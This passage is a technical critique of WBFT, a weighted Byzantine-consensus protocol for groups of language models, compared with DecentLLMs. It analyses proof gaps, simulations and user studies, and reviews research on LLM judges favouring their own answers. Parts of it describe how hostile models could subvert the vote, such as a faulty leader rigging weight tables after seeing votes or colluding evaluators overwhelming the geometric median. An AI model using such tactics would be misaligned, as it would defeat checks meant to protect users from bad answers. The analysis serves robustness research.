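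2(2f + 1)/n − (3f + 1)/n = (f + 1)/n.

This is the overlap of PBFT's quorums divided by n. It doesn't show that some honest node voted for both blocks unless each node has a weight of exactly 1/n, because otherwise f faulty nodes can hold more than f/n of the weight. The proof doesn't use the protocol's weights. This part is easy to repair by limiting the faulty nodes' total weight instead of their number, but WBFT would then have to ensure that the weights respect the limit.

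A second gap remains even with equal votes. The contradiction depends on honest nodes never voting for two blocks that compete for the same place. PBFT's followers obey this rule, but the WBFT algorithms do not include it. A faulty leader could propose one treatment for a patient, collect approvals, and then propose a different treatment for the same place in its chain. An honest follower might judge both at least as good as its own suggestion and approve both.

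The proofs also count all n models, although only K of them vote. Three faulty models out of ten are within the stated limit, but if all three are among five voters with equal weights, they hold 0.6 of the vote and can both block decisions and support conflicting ones. Luo and colleagues expect the clustering step to keep untrustworthy models out of the vote, but the proofs do not assume this. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) also studies a system in which a committee votes and the other nodes only observe, but its committee always has 3f + 1 members. By that standard, a network of ten models would need all ten to vote in order to withstand any three faulty ones.

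The second property, consistency, is that if one honest node commits a block, all honest nodes eventually commit it. Luo and colleagues subtract f/n from the approving weight, which leaves (f + 1)/n from honest nodes. They argue that because the weights of Byzantine nodes are at most f, majority voting ensures consistency. This bound compares a weight with a number of nodes. The weights of all nodes add up to 1, so the bound holds whenever f is at least 1, even if every node is faulty.

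It is also unclear which majority vote the proofs refer to. The published algorithms include no step for informing the followers, so a leader that crashes just after recording a block may be the only node that knows of the decision. WBFT would need such a step before its consistency could be proved.

### Retrying until the group decides

The liveness theorem guarantees that any answer submitted by honest nodes will eventually enter a block. That would be odd for WBFT, since the vote is meant to reject answers that the other models can improve on.

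Luo and colleagues consider two obstacles. If a follower receives a block without the answer itself, it asks its neighbours for the text that matches the hash. This is a sensible remedy for lost data. For a shortage of votes they rely on the retry by the same leader, with waiting times that grow exponentially, and they give the probability of success after k attempts as

1 − (f/(3f + 1))ᵏ.

With four nodes and one fault, the formula gives 0.75 after one attempt and about 0.999 after five. It would make sense if each attempt picked a new leader at random and failed only when that leader was faulty. But in WBFT, a leader that is faulty on the first attempt is still faulty on the fifth.

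An honest leader can also fail repeatedly. In the five-model example, model 3 fell short because models 1 and 2 chose their own answers over its answer, and waiting longer would not change that. The followers may write slightly different answers on the next attempt, which might change a vote, but the formula does not measure that chance.

Luo and colleagues conclude that WBFT achieves liveness with probability 1 under partial synchrony, "where message delays are bounded by known time". But if a known limit always holds, the network is synchronous, which is an easier setting in which a node can eventually treat a missing message as a fault. This flaw matters less than the others, because exponentially growing waiting times would also work under partial synchrony, where the limit is unknown.

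A liveness claim for WBFT would have to assume that the leader is honest, that messages arrive in time, and that honest voters with more than two-thirds of the weight judge the leader's answer at least as good as their own. PBFT has no counterpart to the last condition. Whether it holds depends on the models and the question, so a proof about messages cannot establish it.

### When each leader sets the weights

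The derivation of the two-thirds rule used the same table of weights for both quorums, but in WBFT each leader has its own table and may revise it between rounds.

Suppose four honest nodes, A, B, C and D, have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one table and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in another. A and B form a quorum under the first table, and C and D form a quorum under the second. The two quorums share no members, so they can approve contradictory answers even though no node is faulty.

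Smaller changes weaken the guarantee in proportion. If a share d of the weight moves between nodes from one table to the next, a quorum under the new table had more than 2/3 − d of the weight under the old one, so its overlap with any old quorum has more than 1/3 − d of the old weight. If a tenth of the weight moves, the faulty nodes may hold only about 0.23 of the old weight instead of 0.33.

Two leaders that answer separate questions on separate chains may not need overlapping quorums. But quorums must overlap when a leader changes its weight table while an answer is still pending, or when a replacement leader must find out what its predecessor's quorum approved. A faulty leader can also choose the table after seeing the votes. If only its allies approved its answer, it can give them more than two-thirds of the weight, and followers have no way to detect this under the published algorithms.

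Gifford's method for changing votes safely is to write the new voting rules to a set of copies that includes both a write quorum under the old rules and one under the new rules. Anyone still using the old rules will therefore reach a copy that holds the new ones before completing a read. AWARE uses the agreement protocol itself to change weights safely. Nodes submit their measurements as ordinary requests, so all honest nodes receive the same data in the same order, calculate the same new weights, and adopt them together through a view change. WBFT could handle its ratings this way, with one table for the whole group, but leaders could then no longer judge the other models for themselves.

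Nodes can agree on a table whose contents are inaccurate. AWARE's weights depend on message delays, and for each pair of nodes it uses the larger of their two reports, so one lying node cannot make its connection look faster than it is. Chotkan and colleagues point out that two faulty nodes can still understate the delay between them, and found that overstating delays can also do damage. Faulty nodes can also gain high weights by behaving honestly, then slow the system down later. Chotkan and colleagues respond by filtering the reports and learning from how each configuration performed. Ratings of answers are open to the same kinds of manipulation and are harder to check than delays.

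*The Weighted Byzantine Agreement Problem* gives an update rule under which no correct process ever loses weight. A faulty process loses all of its weight once correct processes holding at least a quarter of the total weight suspect it. WBFT cannot guarantee that correct processes keep their weight, because it is supposed to lower the weight of honest models that answer badly.

### Signatures that count weight

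A follower in WBFT needs proof that the approving votes carried enough weight, but an ordinary threshold signature proves only that enough nodes signed. *Threshold Signatures from Inner Product Argument* (Das, Camacho and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to prove the weight as well. The traditional way is to give heavier nodes more key shares, which soon becomes cumbersome. In the five-model example, weights with three decimal places would require 1,000 shares, and model 1 would have to produce 250 partial signatures for each vote.

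Multisignatures are simpler for small groups. Each node has one key, and the leader combines the signatures and attaches a list of who signed. The verifier then looks up the signers' keys and adds up their weights. The work grows with the number of signers, which would be a burden for a blockchain with thousands of nodes but would hardly matter for ten language models.

Larger networks can use a weighted threshold signature. In the scheme by Das and colleagues, the leader attaches a short proof that the signers' keys and weights were added up correctly. The signature is 536 bytes however many nodes sign, and checking it takes about 8 milliseconds. *hinTS*, by Garg, Jain and colleagues, lets the threshold and the weights change without a new round of key distribution. With 1,000 signers, the leader combines the signatures in under half a second, compared with 46 seconds for the traditional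 method when weights range up to about a thousand. *Differential Trust* (2026) uses a similar check in a system whose weights change from one period to the next.

Tonkikh and Freitas instead replace large weights with a few whole-number "tickets" that preserve the important inequalities. For the Aptos blockchain, with 104 participants and a total stake of about 847 million, 27 tickets are enough to ensure that any group of participants with less than a third of the stake holds less than half of the tickets. But rounding can reduce fault tolerance. In one of their examples, the simplest conversion turns a protocol that tolerates faults in just under a third of its nodes into one that tolerates faults in nodes holding just under a quarter of the weight.

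These schemes prove that someone added up a given table of weights correctly. Garg and colleagues describe a use close to WBFT, in which programs on a blockchain accept outside data from nodes that they weight by reputation. The program's developer chooses those weights, whereas in WBFT they are chosen by the leader, who also wrote the answer under review. The followers would therefore still have to trust the leader's table, even if the weighted signature were perfect.

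### An agreed answer and a true one

Suppose all of this were repaired: the network had one agreed table of weights, faulty nodes with less than a third of the total weight, a rule against double voting, a way to replace leaders and a signature that proves weight. The proofs would establish that the network approves at most one answer for each place in its record, and that the user can detect any later change to it. The answer could still be false, for example if every model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

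The proofs would also guarantee that honest models with more than one-third of the total weight judged an approved answer at least as good as their own, because approval requires more than two-thirds of the weight and less than one-third can be faulty. This is a real obstacle for an attacker, but it doesn't guarantee clear support among honest models. For example, if faulty models with 0.30 of the weight and honest models with 0.37 approve an answer, it passes even though honest models with 0.33 rejected it.

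Theorists have long separated agreement from the quality of the value agreed on. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a weak form of Byzantine agreement in which the inputs restrict the result only if every process is correct. If even one process is faulty, the others may agree on any value. Stronger validity rules tie the result to what honest nodes proposed, but honest language models can still propose false claims.

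Gifford ended his paper by suggesting another use for weights. He wrote that if nodes have different chances of being correct, weighting their responses will make a correct decision more likely. This is a claim about probability, and it requires evidence about how often each node is right and whether the nodes tend to be wrong together.

Weights chosen for accuracy can also conflict with fault tolerance. *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) calculates optimal weights from validators' records. In an example with five validators, it gives two of them 0.392 each and the other three 0.072 each. These weights match the standard rule for pooling independent votes if the first two validators are right 90% of the time and the others 60%. Under that rule, a validator that is right with probability p gets a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). Each of the two best validators holds more than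 a third of the total weight, so under a two-thirds rule either could block every decision alone.

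## What the simulations measure

Luo and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often a group of models approves an answer and how quickly it does so. Both depend on the models as well as the protocol. The simulations started with ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and WBFT's clustering step selected five of them to vote.

Luo and colleagues compared WBFT with PBFT, VaaP and ABC-PBFT. VaaP (Votes-as-a-Proof) runs several chains in parallel. ABC-PBFT uses a search method modelled on foraging bees to select a few nodes, again five, and runs PBFT among them. They repeated the comparison with α, the emphasis on answer quality, at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

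The quality weights came from the volunteers' ratings. Average ratings ranged only from 77.6 out of 100 for SparkDesk to 88.7 for Qwen 2.5, but the conversion to weights gave SparkDesk 0.027 and Qwen 2.5 0.206, a nearly eightfold difference.

Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores from three normal distributions, not from observations of the models. Each distribution had a mean of 0.1, with variances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the scores were kept between 0 and 1. These parameters are inconsistent with that range, because values between 0 and 1 that average 0.1 can have a variance of at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The simulation must therefore have changed the distributions, for instance by discarding values outside the range and rescaling the rest, but the paper does not explain how. With that method, the distribution labelled as the widest would give the ten models slightly more equal trust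 shares than the one labelled as the narrowest.

### The reported gains

WBFT performed better than the other protocols on all three measures. When each vote had a 90% chance of being a yes, the other protocols already succeeded more than 98% of the time, and WBFT improved on them by 1.2%. Its latency, the time needed to reach a decision, was 27% to 83% lower. Its throughput, the number of requests handled per second, was over 90% higher when 90% of radio transmissions succeeded.

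Luo and colleagues also removed the clustering step and the weights in turn, and each removal made all three measures worse. They ran this test only with the widest trust distribution, where WBFT had its largest lead. Giving trust more weight improved success rates and speed, while giving quality more weight increased user satisfaction but made agreement less efficient.

### A rate of approval

The first measure is called "consensus security", but it is the chance that a proposal collects more than two-thirds of the weight when each voter votes yes with probability p. It does not distinguish good proposals from harmful ones, so the protocol would score perfectly if every model approved a dangerous answer and zero if the group correctly rejected it.

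Luo and colleagues also do not report how many of the ten models are malicious or how they vote. They attribute WBFT's higher score to the reduced voting power of malicious models, but a simulation would need malicious models with their own voting behaviour to test that explanation.

Besides random sampling, they give a formula for the success rate, equation 9 in the paper:

P(approval) = 1 − Φ( (2/3 − p) / √(npσ² + p(1 − p)/n) )

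Here n is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of their weights, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The approving weight is the total weight of the models that vote yes. Its average is p because the weights average 1/n. The expression under the square root is its variance, which comes partly from the spread of the weights and partly from the chance outcome of the votes. The formula approximates the distribution of the approving weight with a bell curve.

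The second and third columns below show the formula's values for ten models. A spread of 0.05 is realistic, since the ten published quality weights have a standard deviation of about 0.058. The last column corrects an error explained below the table.

| Chance of a yes, p | Equal weights | Spread of 0.05 | Spread of 0.05, weights adding up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.195 | 0.173 |
| 2/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
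| 0.8 | 0.854 | 0.759 | 0.827 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.906 | 0.986 |

Unequal weights make the vote total less predictable. This can only lower the chance of approval for a proposal that usually passes, but a proposal that usually fails may pass when enough heavily weighted voters happen to approve it. Making the weights more unequal therefore raises the approval rate only when p is below two-thirds.

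Luo and colleagues claim that a larger variance raises the approval rate in general. They reason that the mean trust value, 0.1, is below the threshold of two-thirds. But their formula compares the threshold with p, the chance of a yes vote, not with the mean trust value. At p = 0.9, where they report the gain of 1.2%, the formula predicts a lower approval rate for unequal weights than for equal ones.

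The formula also lets every weight vary independently, so the weights need not add up to 1. As a result, it gives an approval rate of only about 0.98 when every model is certain to vote yes. If the weights must add up to 1, the first term under the root becomes np(1 − p)σ². Spread then has a much smaller effect in the same direction, as the last column shows.

The reported success rates are harder to explain with fewer voters. By direct calculation, ten equal votes with p = 0.9 reach the threshold 98.7% of the time, which matches the figure for the other protocols. Five equal votes reach it only 91.9% of the time, because four of the five must be yes. No choice of weights can raise five independent voters above 94.8%, so the selected voters must have differed from the others in a way the paper doesn't describe. For example, the simulation may have counted the leader's vote as a certain yes.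 A leader with a large weight would then need few other yes votes, which would raise the success rate but also make it easier for a malicious leader to get its answer approved.

### What weights could do against hostile models

The formula assumes that a model's weight is unrelated to how it votes. This excludes WBFT's intended benefit, which arises when the models that vote badly have little weight.

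Suppose three of ten models are hostile and always vote against a good answer, while each of the seven honest models approves it with probability 0.9. With equal weights, all seven honest models must approve, which happens 48% of the time. If each hostile model instead has a weight of 0.02 and the honest models share the remaining 0.94 equally, approval from any five honest models is enough, and the answer passes 97% of the time.

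The same weights also reduce a bad answer's chance of passing, from 13% to 3% if the hostile models always support it and each honest model wrongly approves it 30% of the time.

Weighting can protect the group by a wide margin if the leader knows which models are hostile, but randomly drawn trust scores don't provide that information. A convincing test would make some models hostile, let the leader learn trust scores from the models' answers and votes, and count how often good and bad answers passed.

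### Latency without the models

WBFT's latency figures are radio transmission times. Luo and colleagues calculate the time for one decision as 2nT, where T is the time one transmission takes at a given success rate on a narrow, 10-kilobit-per-second channel. The calculation doesn't include the time a model takes to write or judge an answer.

Part of the gain comes from having fewer voters. Luo and colleagues assume four clusters in these runs, although five models voted elsewhere in the simulation. If n counts only the voters, going from ten to four cuts 2nT by 60% even without weighting.

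The calculation also ignores message length. At 10 kilobits per second, a 200-word answer takes about a second to send, and every follower sends its own answer back. Luo and colleagues treat a "no" vote like a lost transmission, because either way the leader lacks an endorsement. But a follower can resend a lost vote quickly, while a leader whose answer is rejected has to write a new one.

Language models take much longer to write their answers than the radio delays in this calculation. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports timings for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions. A single vote among the three took 10 to 12 seconds, and five rounds of debate took 42 to 53 seconds. WBFT's followers start writing only after the leader's answer arrives, so with models like these, one round would take around 20 seconds.

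Waiting for the slowest model can lengthen a vote further. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. On school arithmetic, the fastest model in a round took 1.3 seconds and the slowest took 15.2. On competition mathematics, the times were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. Their protocol stops as soon as enough models agree, which cut the average time on arithmetic from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds with commercial models. However, it tolerates only models that stop responding, not models that lie.

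A WBFT leader could likewise stop counting once it had two-thirds of the weight, unless a slow model held so much weight that the others could not reach two-thirds without it. The clustering step would not reliably keep a slow model from holding that much weight, because it screens for message delay and not for the time a model takes to generate an answer. Leaving out one slow model would not be enough either, because in the arithmetic test DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

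Throughput has the same problem. Parallel chains and pipelining let the network start more questions at once, but every voter must answer each one. If five leaders each submit a question, each of the five voters must write five answers. Once the models' hardware is fully occupied, a faster radio protocol changes where questions wait but doesn't increase throughput.

### When leaders fail

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) included model time when they compared leader-based designs with their own leaderless system, in which some models write answers in parallel and others score them. Their system took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were faulty. The leader-based designs, one of them patterned on WBFT, slowed down almost in proportion to the number of faulty agents, because the group had to run another round of model calls each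 time a leader failed.

Jo and Park simulated the designs' communication patterns and assumed a worst case in which all the faulty agents lead one after another. If three of ten models are faulty and leaders are picked at random without repeats, the first three leaders are all faulty only once in 120 times. On average, 0.375 faulty leaders precede the first honest one. Long runs of faulty leaders are more likely if an attacker can target the current leader, and honest leaders whose answers the others reject also add delays. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) makes the same criticism of WBFT, that consecutive faulty leaders force high-overhead re-elections.

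Weights can also add a smaller delay. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* measured ordinary replicated servers after the leader crashed. In Europe, clients waited 582 milliseconds with weighted voting and 451 milliseconds with an equal-vote committee. The crashed leader had carried a high voting weight that several lighter nodes had to replace, so the smallest quorum grew from five nodes to ten. The extra delay lasted only until the system next adjusted its weights. Both waits are much shorter than the time a language model needs to write a paragraph.

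### Milliseconds on the road

In their use case for self-driving cars, Luo and colleagues require the fleet to agree "within milliseconds". For their driving test, they had volunteers score written instructions and reported no response times.

Current general-purpose models are far too slow for this. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them drive a Toyota Corolla around a cone course at low speed. The car could keep moving while a model was thinking, and some mistakes came from models acting on outdated images. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the 127-metre course, on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Claude Fable 5.1 got no further than 45% of the way. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers the same distance in under five seconds.

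Models built for driving are much faster. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a driving model that reasons in words, from 717 to 151 milliseconds per decision. *AutoMoT* (2026) reports 37 milliseconds for a model that updates its reasoning less often than its actions, while another system in the same comparison took over 10 seconds in its slow reasoning mode. These times are for one model deciding alone, before any other car has seen its plan.

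Communication between cars adds to that. *MIND-CAVs* (2026) estimates that one exchange of messages of about 20 tokens or fewer between a car and a nearby server takes 335 milliseconds if the server accepts the car's plan and 690 milliseconds if it revises the plan. A car on a motorway travels about 20 metres in 690 milliseconds. WBFT would need a further exchange for its commit phase.

A slower agreement could still be useful if the cars did not have to wait for it. *CoLMIN* (2026) simulates cars that negotiate through language models only when their intentions conflict, while a conventional controller handles the rest of the driving. The negotiation lasts at most three rounds, and if no plan has scored well enough by then, the system uses the best one. A fleet using WBFT would similarly need each car to brake on its own during the vote.

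## Whether voting selects better answers

The simulations counted only approvals, and an approved answer can still be poor. Luo and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the answers to find out whether WBFT gives users better ones.

### Fifteen volunteers

Luo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers from seven countries and gave the models five kinds of task. The models had to recall the start of a conversation after 20 rounds, help with everyday matters such as cooking and spotting fraud, produce poems and pictures, solve mathematical problems, and write code.

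The volunteers gave three systems scores out of 100. In the first, each volunteer used one of the ten models, picked at random. The second combined several models through a central coordinator, without WBFT, and the third used WBFT. Average satisfaction with WBFT was 20.5% higher than with a single model and 8.8% higher than with the centrally coordinated models.

Together, these figures put the centrally coordinated system about 11% above a single model, so roughly half of the total gain came without WBFT. The other half is hard to attribute to voting. As with the simulations, Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to WBFT's resistance to malicious models without reporting how many malicious models took part. They also don't explain how the central coordinator chose its answers.

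The test is also partly circular, because the same 15 volunteers had supplied the initial quality scores using the same questions. Leaders therefore gave more weight to models whose answers these volunteers already liked, which would raise the later ratings even if nobody else shared their taste. New questions and new raters would have avoided this. Luo and colleagues also don't report blinding, so the volunteers may have known which system they were rating.

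The size of the gain is surprising too. Because ratings stop at 100, a gain of 20.5% is possible only if a single model averaged less than about 83. If that average was 77.6, the rating these volunteers had earlier given the lowest-rated of the ten models, WBFT would have averaged 93.5, almost five points more than the best model's 88.7. A group can outperform its best member if different models are best at different questions, but it would have to pick the right model very reliably to gain that much.

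### The driving test

For the self-driving car use case, Luo and colleagues took 20 complex accidents from a public dataset and described each in writing. GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi each wrote an instruction for avoiding the accident, and the other models voted on how safe the instruction was. The 15 volunteers then rated every instruction and the models' final choice.

The final choices had an average rating of 92.25, compared with between 86 and 88 for the single models. Their ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.07, compared with between 3.95 and 5.18 for the single models. Luo and colleagues conclude that WBFT makes the output better and far more consistent.

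If the ratings of the four instructions were independent and followed a bell curve with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 4.5, a vote that always picked the best one would give an average of about 91.6 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The reported average is slightly higher, which could be chance with only 20 accidents. The reported standard deviation is a third of the calculated one, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

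WBFT is not designed to always select the best instruction. With four equal votes, an instruction needs three to pass, so the second-best can pass with votes from the model that wrote it and the two models that did worse. If the group considers the instructions in random order and adopts the first that passes, it will adopt the best and the second-best equally often. The average would then be about 90.0, even if every model judged exactly as the volunteers did.

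Luo and colleagues don't explain what the standard deviation measures. It could describe differences between accidents, between volunteers or between all the individual ratings. If they averaged the 15 volunteers' ratings before calculating the deviation for the final choices, but used individual ratings for the single models, that difference alone would make the deviation for the final choices much smaller. For example, 4.5 divided by the square root of 15 is about 1.16, close to the reported 1.07.

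The volunteers may also have rated the final choice generously if they knew it was the group's. Or the models' strengths may have complemented one another, so that at least one instruction was good for every accident, which would raise the average and reduce the spread. Accidents that are hard for every model would have the opposite effect. The individual ratings would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper gives only the averages and deviations.

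### A good enough answer can beat the best one

The driving example reflects a general limit of voting on one proposal at a time. Suppose seven models have equal votes and agree on how good each of their seven answers is. If the leader's answer ranks third, the two models with better answers vote against it, while the leader and the four models with worse answers vote for it. The third-best answer passes with five of seven votes, which is more than two-thirds, although all seven models rated two other answers higher.

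In general, a leader whose answer ranks r-th among n gets n − r + 1 votes. That is more than two-thirds of n if

r < n/3 + 1.

The top three answers can pass in a network of seven models, and the top 34 can pass in a network of a hundred. Adding models therefore doesn't make the vote more selective. If users pick their leaders at random, an approved answer in the seven-model network is the best one only a third of the time.

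The vote filters out the worse answers, as long as the models judge well. With a simple majority, as in an example by Jo and Park, even the fourth-best of seven answers passes. A higher threshold would filter more strictly, but it would reject more leaders, and a smaller number of faulty models could block a decision.

### Scoring all the answers at once

DecentLLMs, Jo and Park's leaderless system, avoids this problem by comparing all the answers in the same round. It divides the models into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score them. The user sends the question to all the workers, which answer in parallel without seeing one another's work. The workers then send their answers to the evaluators through a broadcast protocol that prevents a faulty worker from sending different answers to different evaluators.

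Each evaluator gives every answer between 0 and 20 points on five criteria:

- whether it contradicts known facts;
- whether it invents facts;
- whether it follows the instructions;
- whether it fits the context of the question;
- whether its reasoning is consistent.

Higher scores are better on all five, and an answer can earn up to 100 points. The evaluators share their scores through the same kind of broadcast, so every honest evaluator holds the same scores, combines them by the same rule and picks the same winner. The evaluators break ties by comparing hashes. Each evaluator then sends the winning answer to the user, who can check that a majority reported the same one.

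DecentLLMs assumes that messages always arrive within a known time, which is a stronger assumption than PBFT's. In return, it is meant to work as long as a majority of the workers and a majority of the evaluators are honest, whereas PBFT needs more than two-thirds of its nodes to be honest.

### The geometric median

If the scores were averaged, a single dishonest evaluator could distort the result a lot. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 82 and 84 points, and two faulty ones give it 0. The average is 49.2, but the median, the middle of the five scores, is 80. The faulty evaluators can't lower the median further, because 80 stays in the middle however low their scores are.

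DecentLLMs has five scores per evaluator instead of one, so it uses the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to several dimensions. Each evaluator's five scores for an answer are the coordinates of a point. The geometric median of the points x₁, …, xₙ is the point z that makes the total distance

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

as small as possible. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* describes it as a tug-of-war: the 2021 paper lets each voter pull z towards its own point with the same force, however far away that point is. The geometric median is where the pulls cancel out. With an ordinary average, the pull grows with distance, so a voter can gain more influence by being more extreme.

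This is why a minority can't pull the geometric median far. Suppose eight honest points lie close together and seven faulty points lie far away in one direction. If z moved a long way towards the faulty points, the honest points would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, with a combined force of almost eight. The faulty points would pull with a force of at most seven, so z could not stay there.

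Close to the honest points, though, their pulls point in different directions and partly cancel, so the faulty points can move z somewhat. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) gives a limit. If at most a share α of the points, with α below one-half, lie more than a distance r from some centre, the geometric median is no further from that centre than

r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

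The limit is 1.15r for α = 1/3, 1.51r when six of 14 evaluators are faulty, and 2.07r when seven of 15 are. It also grows with r, so a faulty minority can move the result further when the honest evaluators disagree.

In one dimension, an evaluator can't bring the median closer to its preferred score by exaggerating, but in several dimensions it sometimes can, because moving its point changes the direction of its pull. Weights would be easy to add. Each evaluator would pull with a force equal to its weight, and faulty evaluators would have to hold less than half of the total weight.

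### How well DecentLLMs chose

Jo and Park tested the system on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The workers were up to nine small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The evaluators were mostly much stronger, and included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority.

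However, Jo and Park did not run the quorum protocols. They ranked the workers' answers and assumed that the leader always had roughly the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass. With nine workers and a two-thirds quorum, that is the fourth-best answer. It would get six of the nine votes, so it would fail in WBFT, which requires more than two-thirds. A leader picked at random would often have a better answer than the assumed one. But real followers would have had to rely on their own ability to judge answers, which might have made the quorum protocols do worse.

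With 100 questions, a lead of seven could also be due to chance. The lead of 21 over the simple majority is much less likely to be due to chance, but it depends on the same assumption about leaders.

Two simpler comparisons are missing: the option that most workers chose, which could be counted because the questions were multiple-choice, and the answer that one of the evaluators would have given alone. The evaluators were much stronger than the workers, so some of the 71 correct choices may be due more to Claude or Gemini than to the method of combining scores.

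An example that Jo and Park describe in detail shows both the strength and the weakness of the system. Ten workers, one of them faulty, answered a question. Eight honest evaluators and one faulty evaluator scored the answers. These are the scores for four of the workers.

| Worker | Answer | Honest evaluators' scores, from lowest to highest | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | 66, 82, 83, 84, 96, 99, 100, 100 | 88.2 |
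| 8 | Wrong | 49, 66, 66, 82, 85, 95, 100, 100 | 83.0 |
| 3 | Correct | 19, 45, 49, 55, 57, 75, 80, 100 | 55.6 |
| 9 (faulty) | Wrong | 0, 6, 7, 22, 34, 35, 38, 39 | 28.5 |

The system picked worker 7's answer, which was correct. But worker 8's wrong answer scored 83.0, far above worker 3's correct one, and two honest evaluators gave it full marks. No method of combining scores can correct a mistake that most of the evaluators make, and models often make the same mistakes. Jo and Park list the reliability of the scoring as a problem for future work.

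They then added more faulty evaluators to this example. Each gave the faulty worker 100 points and the honest workers none. With eight honest evaluators and six faulty ones, the system still picked a correct answer, but with a seventh faulty evaluator it picked the faulty worker's answer.

Jo and Park attribute the failure to the theoretical limit of the geometric median, but seven out of 15 is still a minority. The more likely cause is that the honest evaluators disagreed about which criteria the faulty answer failed. Each evaluator pulls the geometric median toward its own scores with equal force, so eight honest pulls in different directions could add up to less than the seven faulty ones. The geometric median would then stay exactly at the faulty evaluators' scores, which were full marks. The ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood even seven faulty evaluators, with 66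 points for worker 7 and only 39 for worker 9.

The attack in this test was also crude. Jo and Park made workers faulty by inserting advertisements and changing numbers, so honest evaluators gave their answers low scores. An attacker would do better to support a wrong answer that looks convincing. If the one faulty evaluator had given worker 8 full marks and everyone else zero, the ordinary median would have been 85 for worker 8 and 84 for worker 7, so the wrong answer would have won. The geometric median might give a different result, but it too can protect the best answer only if the honest evaluators score that answer clearly above the others.

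### When a model judges its own answer

Every vote in WBFT depends on a model scoring its own answer, which never happens in DecentLLMs. If followers overrate their own work, bad answers are less likely to pass, but the group also rejects good ones.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered each question, and then each model ranked all eight answers without being shown which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Showing the names made the effect slightly smaller.

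On average, the models ranked their own answer above a competing one 65% of the time. If all eight had agreed on the ranking of every set of answers, the figure would have been 50%. In a WBFT network of these models with equal votes, approval would take six of the eight votes, but the average leader would get about 3.4, including its own, compared with 4.5 if the models agreed on the rankings.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the others 99.4% of the time. The other models also tended to rank its answer first, so most of those judgements may have been right. As a follower, Claude Opus 5 would vote against almost every leader, and if its good ratings gave it more than a third of the weight, almost no answer except its own could pass.

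Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so they could not tell which judgements were mistaken. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. They looked at cases in which either the judging model or its competitor was right, but not both. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better judges. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right at least 95% of the time when they preferred their own answers.

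The same models judged badly when their own answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. The two findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when its competitor is right. In WBFT, a strong follower is therefore good at stopping a leader's mistake but often fails to recognise a correct answer when its own is wrong.

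A model that could not solve a problem may prefer its own answer because it cannot tell which solution is right, not because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge preferred the replacement just as often, authorship could not be the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, but the remainder was still significant in about half of the tests.

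Hiding who wrote an answer can reduce favouritism, but it does not help a judge that cannot solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that models judged their own mistakes more accurately if they reasoned step by step first. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning first helped some models under their stricter test, but Qwen models sometimes got worse.

Knowing the author can still change a judgement. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. All the models chose from the same ready-made sentences, so writing style could not reveal the author. Without author labels, self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between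 choices, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion.

They then labelled some choices as the judge's own and others as another model's, sometimes falsely. On a scale from 1 to 7, choices labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of which model had made them. Six of the ten models both raised their scores for choices labelled as their own and lowered them for choices labelled as another model's. A similar test with research proposals found a smaller effect on the overall score. A WBFT follower always knows which answer is its own, so this effect may influence its votes, as may any preference for a familiar style.

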